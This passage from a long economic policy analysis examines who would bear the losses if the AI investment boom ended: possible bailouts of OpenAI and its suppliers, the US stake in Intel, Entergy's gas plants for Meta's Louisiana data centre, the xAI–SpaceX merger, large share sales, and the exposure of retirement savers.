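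However, bankruptcy protects the service partly by letting the company drop expensive contracts, which leaves its suppliers with losses. Suppose OpenAI went bankrupt with three years left on a contract worth $60 billion a year, the average for its deal with Oracle. The supplier finds new tenants at half the price and claims the other $90 billion from OpenAI. If creditors recover 20 cents on the dollar, it receives $18 billion and loses $72 billion, which is more than Oracle's yearly revenue. The supplier could reduce the loss by cancelling orders for chips it had not yet paid for, but its own lenders would be in danger even though the data centre never closed.

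Sacks's argument that rivals would replace a failed lab has a similar limit. It works well if only one company has fallen behind, as investors seemed to think OpenAI had in early December 2026. But if demand for AI falls or investors stop funding all the labs at once, rivals might be unable to take over the failed lab's data centres.

The harm from a large failure would therefore fall mainly on Oracle, CoreWeave and the institutions that lend to them. This gives officials a reason to support those lenders, which they already have some legal powers to do, but much less reason to save OpenAI's shareholders.

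### National security

Lehane bases much of his letter on competition with China. He writes that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added only 51, and he calls electricity a "strategic asset". These figures support building more power stations, but they don't show that the country depends on the survival of any particular AI company.

The government also has cheaper ways to keep an important technology, none of which requires it to repay a lab's investors. It could buy computing or models from a bankrupt lab, give priority to its own orders under the Defense Production Act, or block a sale to a foreign buyer.

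Trump has already shown that he is willing to do without a leading lab, even when replacing its models is not easy. In February 2026, he ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. The order gave the military six months to replace the models.

The national security argument for federal support is stronger for a company with few substitutes. The government took its 10% stake in Intel partly because very few American companies can make advanced chips. Losing one of five AI labs would do less damage to national security, unless that lab was far ahead of the others or the military had built essential systems around its models.

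### What political money has bought

AI companies spend little on federal lobbying compared with what they could gain. In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million, Anthropic about $3 million, and OpenAI about $3 million, up from about $1.8 million in 2024. Meta's total covers all its lobbying, including on children's safety and privacy, so only part of it concerns AI.

The election money is much larger, and the donors are on opposing sides. The totals below are from early 2026, before most of the midterm campaign, so final spending was probably higher.

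| Political group | Main backers | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | $125 million raised in 2025 | Light national rules instead of state laws |
| Meta's own groups | Meta | $65 million | Friendly candidates, mainly in state elections |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic | Stronger AI safety rules |

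The Brockmans also gave $25 million to Trump's main political fund. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta were among the donors to his $300 million White House ballroom. Warren cites the ballroom donations as a reason to fear a bailout.

People also move between the companies and the government. Sacks came to the White House from venture capital, and Kratsios, who received Lehane's letter, had been an executive at the AI data company Scale AI. Lehane once worked in Bill Clinton's White House. Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, became Meta's president in January 2026. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology and security for President Biden. In the bank rescues of 2008, such connections raised a bank's chance of getting money, though most banks without them also got it.

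The industry's results on regulation have been mixed. Much of the industry wanted a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the proposed ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, which helped the companies but could not repeal any of them. New York passed an AI safety law the same month, after the governor had weakened it. Nobody can say how much the industry's money affected these outcomes, since Trump and many Republicans already opposed regulation.

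None of these victories involved giving a company public money. The one time an OpenAI executive publicly suggested a guarantee, officials rejected it within two days. OpenAI's connections did not help it then, though the company was not in trouble and the government had nothing to lose by refusing.

AI companies and their suppliers might not unite behind a rescue of OpenAI. Anthropic or Google could expect to gain customers if OpenAI failed, while Oracle would want OpenAI, its largest customer, to keep paying. But rivals sometimes support each other. In 2008 Ford, which did not need a government loan, asked Congress to help GM and Chrysler because it feared that their collapse would bankrupt the parts makers all three relied on. AI labs also share suppliers, and a rival that depended on CoreWeave or Oracle for computing might prefer a rescue of those companies to a wave of bankruptcies.

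### Why a refusal is hard to keep

Suppose that rescuing a group of AI lenders would cost $50 billion, and refusing would cost the economy $150 billion. Officials may promise to refuse, but when the crisis comes they can save $100 billion by breaking the promise. Lenders who foresee this will charge too little interest for the risk. If bankruptcy courts could limit the damage to $30 billion, refusing would cost less than a rescue, and lenders would have good reason to believe the promise. Preparing for an orderly failure therefore does more to prevent bailouts than a promise alone.

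Sacks's own statements show the pressure officials would face. Less than three weeks after ruling out a bailout, he pointed to AI's contribution to economic growth and wrote that the country "can't afford to go backwards". *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a petition by the political committee The People United, quotes the phrase against him. Sacks was not proposing a rescue, but anyone who believes that a fall in AI investment could cause a recession has a reason to prevent that fall. He has also left office, so he is no longer in a position to keep his promise.

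Democrats in Congress have tried to make a refusal more binding. On 28 October 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters announced a resolution against federal rescues of AI companies, and of financial firms that become insolvent because they invested in AI. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports that, under the resolution, failing companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy and executives who broke the law could face prosecution. The resolution also calls for more disclosure of AI debts. Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress, which the Democrats' gains in the midterms have made more likely.

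The resolution is not binding and would leave the existing rescue powers in place. Its calls for direct help to households and for job programmes could do more to make a refusal to rescue companies believable, because they would reduce the harm from letting companies fail. But it also calls for safeguards for retirement savings. If a life insurer lost heavily on chip loans and the government used public money to protect its customers' annuities, taxpayers would still be covering losses on AI debt, though most people would find that much easier to accept than a payment to OpenAI.

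A direct rescue would probably be very unpopular. Stan cites polling in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centres, though this does not measure their views on a bailout. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing a bailout. Three weeks after the resolution, the Revolving Door Project, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), asked the party to rule out public funds under any circumstances.

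Congress passed the bank rescue of 2008 even though it was unpopular. A company's unpopularity may affect what form government help takes more than whether it comes. Officials who fear a backlash for paying an AI company directly can still buy more computing from it, widen a tax credit, or lend to the funds that hold its suppliers' debt.

Some critics think this has already begun. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, object to a bipartisan bill on construction permits, which they see as part of a White House effort to protect the industry from economic reality. Calling the bill a bailout stretches the word, because faster permits do not repay anyone's losses. They would help companies with half-built data centres, but the added competition could hurt lenders to finished ones.

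## The US stake in Intel and Louisiana's power plants: public money already committed

In one week in August 2025, the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, and Louisiana's electricity regulator approved three gas-fired power plants for Meta's Hyperion data centre. Both decisions exposed the public to how the AI boom turns out, though neither was a bailout. The government committed a fixed sum to Intel, so a crash would change only the value of the government's shares. Louisiana's electricity customers, however, would face their largest bill if Meta stopped buying the power.

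### How grants became shares

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered chipmakers public money to build factories in the United States. By August 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion in grants and was still due $5.7 billion. It was also due $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. The government used these two unpaid sums to buy shares, as Manufacturing Dive explains. According to Intel, it agreed to buy 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each:

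433.3 million × $20.47 = $8.9 billion

Price and Liedtke (2025) put the total at $11.1 billion because they include the $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. The shares were trading above the $20.47 the government paid for each, so it had an immediate paper gain of about $1.9 billion.

The government is a passive investor with no board seat, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't will take a 9.9% ownership stake in Intel*. Under the original grants, Intel had to reach construction milestones before it received each payment, and might have had to share unusually high profits. The deal that gave the government its shares removed most of those conditions, leaving it with less power to make Intel build.

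Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the US government's stake in Intel at $61 billion on 22 June 2026, when Intel's shares closed at a record, and $24 billion on 6 November. At the November value, the government was still about $15 billion ahead, and the shares would have had to fall another 63% to reach the price it paid.

Even below that price, taxpayers could be better off than under the original plan. If the shares fell to $10, the government would have lost about half of its $8.9 billion. But it had already promised Intel that money as a grant, which would have given the government no shares.

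### A shareholder that also makes the rules

The best argument for the deal is that taxpayers who pay for a company's factories should share in its profits. A tax credit or an ordinary grant leaves all the gains with the company's owners. Intel also got its money sooner than it would have under the old conditions.

The government's stake in Intel creates the same conflict of interest that a stake in OpenAI would. Each $1 rise in Intel's share price adds $433 million to the value of the stake, which gives the government a reason to favour Intel when it sets tariffs and export rules or buys chips for the military. Intel warned that the stake could cause "adverse reactions" from foreign customers, investors and partners, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* (2025).

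Owning shares can also make a later rescue look cheaper than it is. Suppose Intel were about to fail, and $10 billion of public money would save $100 billion of share value. The government's shares would account for $9.9 billion of the value saved, so officials could present the rescue as almost free. The other shareholders would keep about $90 billion and contribute only through their taxes.

Intel may not have had much choice about the deal. Earlier that month, President Trump had called for its chief executive to resign. Court documents suggest that the Commerce Department told Intel the stake was not negotiable, even though Intel had already won the grants, as Stan reports in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (2026). The documents come from a lawsuit by Intel shareholder Richard Paisner against the company's board and the department, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's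 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). A judge will hear the case on 10 December. If companies learn that the government may demand shares in return for grants it has already awarded, the government may have to offer larger grants to get the next factory built.

The government has since taken stakes in several smaller companies. In autumn 2025, it took 5% of Lithium Americas, a mining company that needed easier terms on a federal loan, and agreed to pay about $36 million for 10% of another miner, Trilogy Metals. In December, it agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, which develops lasers for making chips.

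A slightly earlier deal, with the rare-earth producer MP Materials, also included a guaranteed minimum price for ten years. The government paid for its MP shares at the start, but the price guarantee costs it money only when the market price falls below the minimum. Electricity customers in Louisiana have taken on a risk more like the price guarantee than the share purchase.

### Why Entergy is building power plants for Meta

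Entergy Louisiana supplies electricity to about 1.1 million customers. Regulated utilities like Entergy profit by building things and charging customers for them, as Energy Connects' *Meta’s Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* explains. The regulator lets the utility recover the cost of a power plant, plus a return for investors, so a very large new customer gives the utility a reason to build more and earn more.

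In October 2024, Entergy applied to build three 754-megawatt power plants for Hyperion. The plants would cost $3.2 billion, or about $5 billion with power lines and other equipment, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). A group of large industrial customers estimated that Hyperion would raise Entergy's power needs in the state by roughly 30%.

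Louisiana normally requires a utility to seek competing bids for new power supplies. Entergy asked for an exemption. Its vice-president, Larry Hand, told the regulator this was because bidding would have taken another year and Meta wanted power quickly. Entergy instead relied partly on prices from bids for a similar plant in Texas. The regulator, an elected five-member commission, approved the plan 4–1 on 20 August 2025.

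Foster Campbell, the commissioner for the area, told colleagues that the Hyperion data centre would bring well-paid jobs to one of the poorest parts of the country, according to the meeting transcript (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2025). Entergy expected the centre to employ 300–500 people.

### Fifteen years of payments for thirty-year plants

Meta's electricity contract lasts 15 years, until 2041, while the plants should last about 30 years. The commission's consultants said that Meta's minimum bills would cover "100% of the cost" of the three plants, but this can be true only of the costs that fall due during the contract.

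The table shows how much customers could have left to pay if they repay the $3.2 billion in equal amounts over 30 years, plus 7% a year on the unpaid balance. The 7% is an invented figure, and the table excludes fuel and running costs.

| $ billion | Years 1–15, when Meta must pay | Years 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Repaying the cost of the plants | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Return for Entergy's investors and lenders | 2.6 | 0.9 |
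| Total | 4.2 | 2.5 |

If Meta left after 15 years, other customers could owe $2.5 billion over the next 15 years. The first year's bill would be about $219 million, an average of $17 a month per customer. A typical household would pay less than the average, because refineries and chemical plants use far more electricity.

Hand told the commission that by 2041 Louisiana would have "half paid for generators". But the plants will take three or four years to build, and the contract is already running. If they open in 2029 and customers pay for them evenly over 30 years, only 12 years will have passed by 2041, and $1.9 billion will remain unpaid. Entergy may be able to reduce this by saving some of Meta's early payments for later. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) refers to such an arrangement, but the public version leaves out the details.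 If the savings run out, Entergy may ask the commission to let it recover the whole shortfall.

Meta would owe a termination fee if it left before 2041. Entergy and the commission's staff tried to make the fee cover the full cost, but Meta did not agree. If Meta left after the plants had run for five years, with $2.7 billion still unpaid and a fee of $1.5 billion, other customers would have to pay the remaining $1.2 billion.

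That money would not be wasted if Louisiana needed the plants anyway. Hand pointed out that by 2041, about 27,000 megawatts of the region's existing gas-fired and steam plants will be roughly 30 years old or more. The three new plants have 2,262 megawatts, 8% of that, so they could probably replace plants that were due to close. This is Entergy's best reply to its critics, but it is much weaker for the early 2030s than for 2041. In an AI crash, other data centres might also stop using power, leaving the region with more plants than it needed.

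### Who pays if Meta leaves

The settlement that the commission approved includes several protections:

- Meta pays a minimum bill even if it uses little power.
- Entergy must obtain guarantees from the parent of the Meta subsidiary that signed the contract.
- Meta pays for the substations and power lines that serve only its site.
- If Meta leaves, Entergy must try to get the best value for the spare power.
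- The commission can refuse to let Entergy charge customers for construction costs that it finds imprudent.

However, the settlement treats the plants as resources for all of Entergy's customers and gives Entergy a reasonable opportunity to recover what it prudently spent on them. Other customers would therefore probably pay most of what Meta did not. The commission did not approve Meta's contract and could later find that Entergy managed it badly, in which case Entergy's shareholders might have to pay. Logan Burke of the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, doubts that the commission would make them pay, and told News From The States that "historically the commission has not done that". The commission's consultant, Lane Sisung, accepted that customers could end up paying for the plants but did not think it likely.

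Businesses as well as consumer groups objected. Dow, ExxonMobil and Shell belong to the industrial group that warned the commission of "unprecedented risk" to existing customers. These companies buy a lot of electricity and would pay a large part of any shortfall. But Walmart and the Sierra Club signed the settlement after winning changes to it.

In early 2026, consumer groups asked the commission to investigate how Hyperion's joint venture, which lets Meta end its lease in 2033, could affect electricity customers. The commission refused. Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* argues that households could have to pay for the plants if Meta ends the lease. But ending the lease would not by itself end the electricity contract, which has its own minimum bills and termination fee. How well customers are protected depends on whether Meta itself or only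 the joint venture guarantees those payments, and the public cannot read the agreements.

Meta and Entergy reply that other customers will benefit. Rachel Peterson, a Meta vice-president, said the company had worked with Entergy so that its "other consumers aren't paying our costs", The Lens (2026) reports. Louisiana Economic Development, a state agency, projects that Meta's contributions to costs such as storm repairs will save other customers about $650 million over 15 years. That would be 41% of the $1.6 billion left to repay after 15 years, so on those figures customers could expect to gain if the chance of Meta leaving them with useless plants was below about 40%.

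The case for the deal is weaker if the $650 million estimate of customers' savings leaves out the cost of a new long-distance power line. Earthjustice puts the line and related work at more than half a billion dollars, which all customers will pay. In that case, if other customers paid the full amount, their savings would fall below $150 million, and the deal would be worthwhile only if the chance was below about 10%.

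### Seven more plants

In March 2026, Meta and Entergy agreed on seven more gas plants for Hyperion, which would bring the total to ten, at a combined cost of nearly $11 billion (Fortune, 2026). If customers still owed half of that when Meta left, the bill would be about $5.5 billion. It could be lower if the new contract is longer than the first. Fortune reports that the new contract lasts 15 years, but Entergy's estimate of about $2 billion in savings from the expansion covers 20 years.

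The expansion also weakens Hand's argument that the region could use the plants if Meta left. The seven new plants have about 5,200 megawatts of capacity, so all ten would equal 28% of the ageing capacity he described, compared with 8% for the first three.

One of the first three plants is already over its original budget, according to *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026). Entergy had fixed the price of the main equipment before the 2025 vote, but not the price of all the labour, concrete and steel.

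Customers may also have to pay for Entergy's planned purchase of a Texas gas plant. Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026) cites a consultant's estimate that the purchase could raise the average bill by $8 or more. Entergy (2026), in a reply to a newspaper, denied that any single customer was the reason for the purchase and said that Meta covers its own costs "and then some". Walton's *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost* (2026) reports that by late July an analyst thought the $1.8 billion purchase was increasingly in doubt.

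The seven plants are the first project under a new fast-track process, according to Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026). In August 2026, the commission rejected, 3–1, a judge's recommendation to let opponents subpoena information on Hyperion's jobs and power demand, according to McEwen's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026). Without a reliable forecast of Meta's demand, outsiders can't judge whether Entergy needs all seven plants.

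Entergy also has unusually close access to the commission. Hawkins found in *Tracked changes* (2026) that Hand twice wrote or edited commissioners' motions. This doesn't prove that the commissioners would otherwise have voted differently, and several had openly supported the project. But they are supposed to decide how much of Entergy's spending its customers must repay.

The commission plans to vote on the seven plants on 16 December. Local groups have asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted the fast-track process without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

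### Pledges and new rules

Meta has signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge to cover the direct costs of the infrastructure it needs, according to The Hayride's *Meta, Entergy in deal to triple power to Hyperion data center* (2026). The pledge may discourage Meta from passing costs on to households, but a binding contract would protect households better in a crash, when Meta would most want to save money.

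Other states have written protections into their electricity rates. According to S&P Global, 20 states had approved at least one large-load tariff by June 2026, and nine more were considering them. These tariffs set prices and conditions for very large users. In Ohio, the utility AEP makes new data centres pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they ask for, even if they use less. S&P Global finds that the southeastern states Entergy serves do not yet have effective protections of this kind.

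A minimum bill protects other customers only as long as the data centre's owner can pay it. Meta probably could, even in a bad year. A neocloud that signed the same contract might go bankrupt, so a deposit or a bank guarantee would matter more in that case.

### Tax exemptions for data centres

Most American states also exempt data centres from sales tax on some of their equipment. Louisiana introduced large tax breaks for data centres in 2024, shortly before Meta announced Hyperion, according to 404 Media. At Louisiana's 5% state sales tax, exempting $50 billion of chips for Hyperion would save Meta $2.5 billion, or $5 million for each of 500 permanent jobs. Meta would save a similar amount each time it replaced the chips.

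Louisiana might not have collected that money even without the exemption, because Meta could have built in another state that offered one. But when most states offer exemptions, technology companies no longer have a tax reason to choose one of those states over another, and they keep the savings whichever one they choose.

No reliable national total exists, partly because some states don't publish the cost. The watchdog group Good Jobs First found in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year. Texas raised its forecast of 2025 losses from $130 million to $1 billion in under two years.

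Entergy has also asked for about $237 million in property tax relief over ten years to offset the cost of upgrading the grid for Meta. Entergy argues that this would keep electricity affordable, but it would do so partly by moving the cost from electricity customers to local taxpayers, who are often the same people.

Tax exemptions cost states the most during a boom, when companies buy the most equipment. In a crash, the yearly cost would fall, but states could not recover the tax they had already given up. Electricity customers, by contrast, are protected by Meta's payments while demand is strong, but their bills would rise if Meta left.

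## xAI's merger into SpaceX and the large share sales of 2026

A struggling AI company may not need public money if a richer company will buy it or investors will buy its shares. In February 2026, the rocket company SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI, which passed xAI's losses to SpaceX's shareholders. Elon Musk runs both companies. In May, SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public. A share sale passes part of those losses to savers, many of whom own shares only through a retirement fund.

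### What SpaceX's shareholders took on

Musk announced the merger on 2 February. It valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX paid with its own shares rather than cash, giving 0.1433 of a share for each xAI share, as SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI* reports. xAI's owners therefore received a fifth of the combined company.

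Musk's stated reason for the merger was electricity. He plans to put AI data centres in orbit, according to *Elon Musk merges SpaceX and xAI in USD 1.25 trillion deal* (Singh, 2026). But xAI also needed money. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue compared with SpaceX. IFR, a financial news service, reported that xAI was using up about $1 billion a month, while SpaceX made a profit of about $8 billion a year. That profit would cover only two-thirds of the cash xAI was using, so xAI would also need money from the share sale.

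Musk had already combined two of his companies in March 2025, when xAI bought his social network X for $45 billion. The deal eased worries about X's debt. X's investors swapped their shares for shares in xAI, then became SpaceX shareholders when xAI merged into SpaceX less than a year later.

In 2025, xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). The combined company's net loss was smaller, at $4.9 billion, which suggests that the rest of SpaceX made money. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026) puts the net loss for the first quarter of 2026 at $4.3 billion, up from $0.5 billion a year earlier. xAI accounted for most of the 2026 quarter's loss, according to Reuters' *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*.

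The table shows what SpaceX's shareholders would lose if xAI turned out to be worth less than the merger price. It assumes the rest of SpaceX is worth $1 trillion.

| True value of xAI ($ billion) | Combined company | Share of SpaceX's old owners (80%) | Share of xAI's old owners (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 125 | 1,125 | 900 | 225 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

In the last row, xAI is worthless, but its owners still have $200 billion, all of it at the expense of SpaceX's owners. Musk was a large shareholder in both, so his gain on xAI would offset some of his loss on SpaceX. Someone who owned only SpaceX shares would have no such gain.

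xAI's lenders probably became safer. A parent company does not owe its subsidiary's debts unless it guarantees them, but SpaceX has a strong reason to keep a $250 billion purchase out of default. SpaceX's own lenders now depend on a company that loses money.

The merger may also have made a public rescue more likely. The US government relies on SpaceX to launch astronauts and military satellites, and SpaceX has few credible competitors. If xAI's losses endangered the rocket business, officials would have a much stronger national security argument for helping the company than they would have had for helping xAI alone. However, they could pay for launches, or support the rocket business through a bankruptcy, without repaying AI investors.

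### Who could buy the next one?

Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are the most likely buyers of a failing AI lab or neocloud, because they have large profits and modest debts. Meta could afford a smaller purchase, but S&P already expects it to spend more than it brings in during 2027. Oracle is one step from losing its investment-grade rating, and SpaceX has its own losses to cover.

Even the strongest three have less spare cash than their profits suggest, because they are spending heavily on new equipment. They could pay in shares, as SpaceX did for xAI, but they would also take on the failing company's commitments. Any of the three could manage CoreWeave's debts and leases, but OpenAI's $730 billion of purchase commitments would be a burden even for Microsoft.

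A buyer can avoid most of these commitments by waiting for a bankruptcy. In an invented example, a neocloud owes $14 billion, and its computers and contracts are worth $10 billion to a hyperscaler.

| What the hyperscaler does | It pays | Its gain or loss | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over the company and repays its debt | $14 billion | Loss of $4 billion | 0 |
| Buys the computers and contracts in bankruptcy | $7 billion | Gain of $3 billion | $7 billion |

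A second bidder could push the bankruptcy price up towards $10 billion. But after a fall in demand, the other hyperscalers might have idle computers of their own and not want to bid. If OpenAI stopped paying Microsoft and Amazon, for example, both would have spare computing power. Buying a neocloud would add to that excess, whereas they could save cash immediately by cutting their own orders.

A buyer could still want a lab's researchers and models, but it doesn't need to buy the whole company to get them. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid it about $650 million, mainly to license its models. That was enough to repay Inflection's investors. A lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts could lose its researchers the same way and still be unable to pay its suppliers.

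### The failing-firm defence

American law bans mergers that may substantially reduce competition. SpaceX and xAI were in different businesses, so their merger did not reduce the number of AI labs. If Google bought OpenAI, it would, and the companies might have to rely on the failing-firm defence. The idea is that a merger does no extra harm if the company would have disappeared anyway. The American authorities' 2023 merger guidelines set three conditions:

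- The company will soon be unable to pay its debts.
- It could not reorganise successfully in bankruptcy.
- It has tried in good faith to find a buyer that would do less harm to competition, and has failed.

Companies rarely meet all three conditions. The second would be especially hard for an AI lab to meet, because its models could keep running during a bankruptcy. The third would also be difficult, because any offer above the assets' liquidation value counts as a reasonable alternative. Making the highest offer would not be enough for a hyperscaler to use the defence.

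An AI lab that looks doomed in the worst month of a crash might later recover, as the food delivery company Deliveroo did during the pandemic. In April 2020, Britain's competition authority provisionally decided to let Amazon buy a stake in Deliveroo because the pandemic seemed about to bankrupt Deliveroo. The company's finances soon improved and the authority dropped that argument, although it later approved the deal for other reasons.

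The effect on competition can be measured with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares. Suppose five AI labs each have 20% of the market:

5 × 20² = 2,000

If one buys another, it has 40%, and the index rises to:

40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800

The guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, so this merger would need a very good defence. If the failing lab closed instead and its customers spread evenly over the other four, the index would be 4 × 25², or 2,500. The merger would leave the market more concentrated than a closure would, but it would avoid some defaults.

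Lenders would gain at first, because a strong company would pay the weak one's bills. Later, more of their loans would depend on the same few companies, as happened with phone networks after the telecoms crash. Those companies could charge customers more and would be harder for a government to let fail.

A private rescue can also damage the rescuer. In 2008, the British government overrode competition concerns so that Lloyds TSB could buy HBOS, a failing bank. HBOS's losses were so large that the combined bank needed public money. Taxpayers owned about 43% of the combined bank when the merger was completed in January 2009, though the government eventually got its money back.

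### Selling the risk to the public

When a company sells new shares, it gets money that it never has to repay. In November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each:

980 million × $83 = $81.3 billion

SpaceX filed in May to sell up to $75 billion of shares, according to Morningstar. The Associated Press called the flotation the largest on record. Including Alphabet's sale in June, the three share sales total as much as $241 billion.

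This helps lenders, because Anthropic can use its $81 billion to pay rent on chips and data centres if revenue is lower than expected. But the money would cover only about a tenth of the $800 billion it has committed to spend on computing. Its new shareholders could lose everything while lenders still receive every payment.

Investors in these companies are paying for profits that may be many years away. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was reportedly seeking, it would be worth 94 times its 2025 revenue. About 200 companies in the S&P 500 had more revenue, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). ION Analytics says few companies have tried to go public with such high spending and losses, and compares SpaceX with the electric carmaker Rivian. Rivian sold shares at $78 in November 2021, and by the end of 2022 they were worth about $18.

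SpaceX's new shareholders would also have little power to stop Musk from spending more on AI. Reuters reports that the filing gives him tight control of the company.

### Why index funds have to buy

An index fund tracks a list of shares, such as the Nasdaq-100, so it has to buy a company's shares when the company joins the list, whatever the price. Index providers decide how soon that happens. According to the asset manager Aristotle Capital, Nasdaq has cut the waiting time for new companies from 12 months to 15 trading days and dropped its minimum for the proportion of a company's shares that the public can trade. FTSE Russell now admits the largest new companies after five days. The S&P 500 had not changed its rules, which normally require a year of trading and a profit over the latest four quarters. A loss-making company like SpaceX could therefore enter a Nasdaq fund within weeks but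 stay out of an S&P 500 fund for years.

Most indexes count only the shares that the public can trade, so index funds have to buy only a small amount at first. Suppose the tradable shares in an index are worth $30 trillion, and index funds own $600 billion of them, or 2%. If a company worth $1.75 trillion sells $75 billion of shares and joins the index, the funds buy about 2% of those shares, or $1.5 billion. Founders and early investors usually agree not to sell for a few months. If all of the company's shares later became tradable, the funds would need to own about $33 billion of them, and would sell $33 billion of other companies' shares to pay for them. Early investors could therefore sell to index funds, which have to buy the shares to match the index.

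The real total would be lower if a founder like Musk kept most of his shares. Aristotle Capital estimates that index funds would have to buy $15–30 billion of shares when three giant companies first joined the indexes, and $50–75 billion or more once all their shares could trade. Those purchases would be large for three companies, but $75 billion is less than 0.1% of an $80 trillion stock market.

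In November 2026 the ECB published Scommegna's *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (2026). In its wider review, the ECB warned that a wave of large flotations could be a sign of "late-cycle exuberance" and that markets were exposed to an abrupt sell-off, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). Companies like to sell shares when prices are high, and many did so just before the dot-com crash. But AI companies also need money for chips, and borrowing all of it would put them in more danger. A flotation is therefore a better warning sign for buyers of shares than for lenders.

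Earlier ECB (2024) research found evidence that index investing may make shares rise and fall together, and identified a risk that it concentrates the market in the largest companies. This affects European savers too. Since late 2023, investment funds and other non-bank investors in the euro area have raised the share of their portfolios in American companies by about 2.7 percentage points through purchases and cut the share in euro-area companies by about 1.5 points, according to an ECB analysis republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business group.

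Bonds may not protect these savers as well as they used to. The ECB found in November 2026 that hyperscalers' growing weight in the euro bond market was strengthening the link between European companies' borrowing costs and American share prices. Early evidence suggested that pension funds and insurers held slightly more hyperscaler bonds than the market average.

### What a crash would cost a retirement saver

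Many American workers save through a 401(k), a workplace retirement account. Employers often enrol them automatically and put their money in a fund that holds shares and bonds, usually partly through index funds.

The table shows part of an invented $100,000 account with $70,000 in an S&P 500 fund and $10,000 in a private credit fund. It uses Aristotle Capital's estimates that the ten largest companies make up about 40% of the index and that the three new companies could reach 4.5–7% within one to two years of listing. The private credit fund has a quarter of its assets in AI loans, like the fund in the first section that lost 12.5% of its capital.

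| Investment | Amount | Assumed fall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | $28,000 | 35% | $9,800 |
| Three newly listed companies | $4,000 | 50% | $2,000 |
| Private credit fund | $10,000 | 12.5% | $1,250 |

The ten largest companies are not all AI companies, so the first estimated loss may be too high. Even so, most savers have much more to lose from shares they already own than from the new flotations or private credit. A 30-year-old could wait for prices to recover, but someone planning to retire next year might have to work longer or live on less.

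### Private assets in retirement plans

American law allows 401(k) plans to offer private credit and unlisted shares. But ERISA, the main law on workplace pensions, requires employers to choose investments prudently, and workers can sue employers who don't. Fear of lawsuits is one reason few plans have offered private assets. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Labor Department to make such investments easier to offer and to look for ways to reduce lawsuits. Days later, the department withdrew a 2021 statement that had cautioned against private equity in typical 401(k) plans. Neither step removed the duty to invest prudently.

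Private assets could spread a saver's risk, and they suit people who won't need their money for decades. But 401(k) savers can usually move their money any day, while private loans are hard to sell and their reported values change slowly. A fund that holds both private and listed assets can pay departing savers by selling its listed shares, which leaves the remaining savers with a higher proportion of loans. Small investors also find it hard to tell whether they own the safe part of a data centre's debt or the part that loses money first.

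### When savers' losses become public losses

A saver who loses money on SpaceX shares bears a private loss, because the saver would have kept any gains. When a Louisiana household pays for an unused power plant, the loss is socialised, because the household never had a share of Meta's profits. Automatic enrolment makes this distinction less clear, because many workers don't know what they own. They can still move their money to another fund, though, while taxpayers can't opt out of a bailout.

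Some retirement losses reach taxpayers directly. American state and local governments promise many of their workers a fixed pension and must usually make up the difference if investments do badly. If a public pension fund has $100 billion, with 45% in shares, and shares fall by 25%, the fund loses about $11 billion. Making up that loss in equal payments over 20 years would cost the government about $560 million a year, not counting any recovery in the market. The money would come from taxes, spending cuts or higher contributions from workers.

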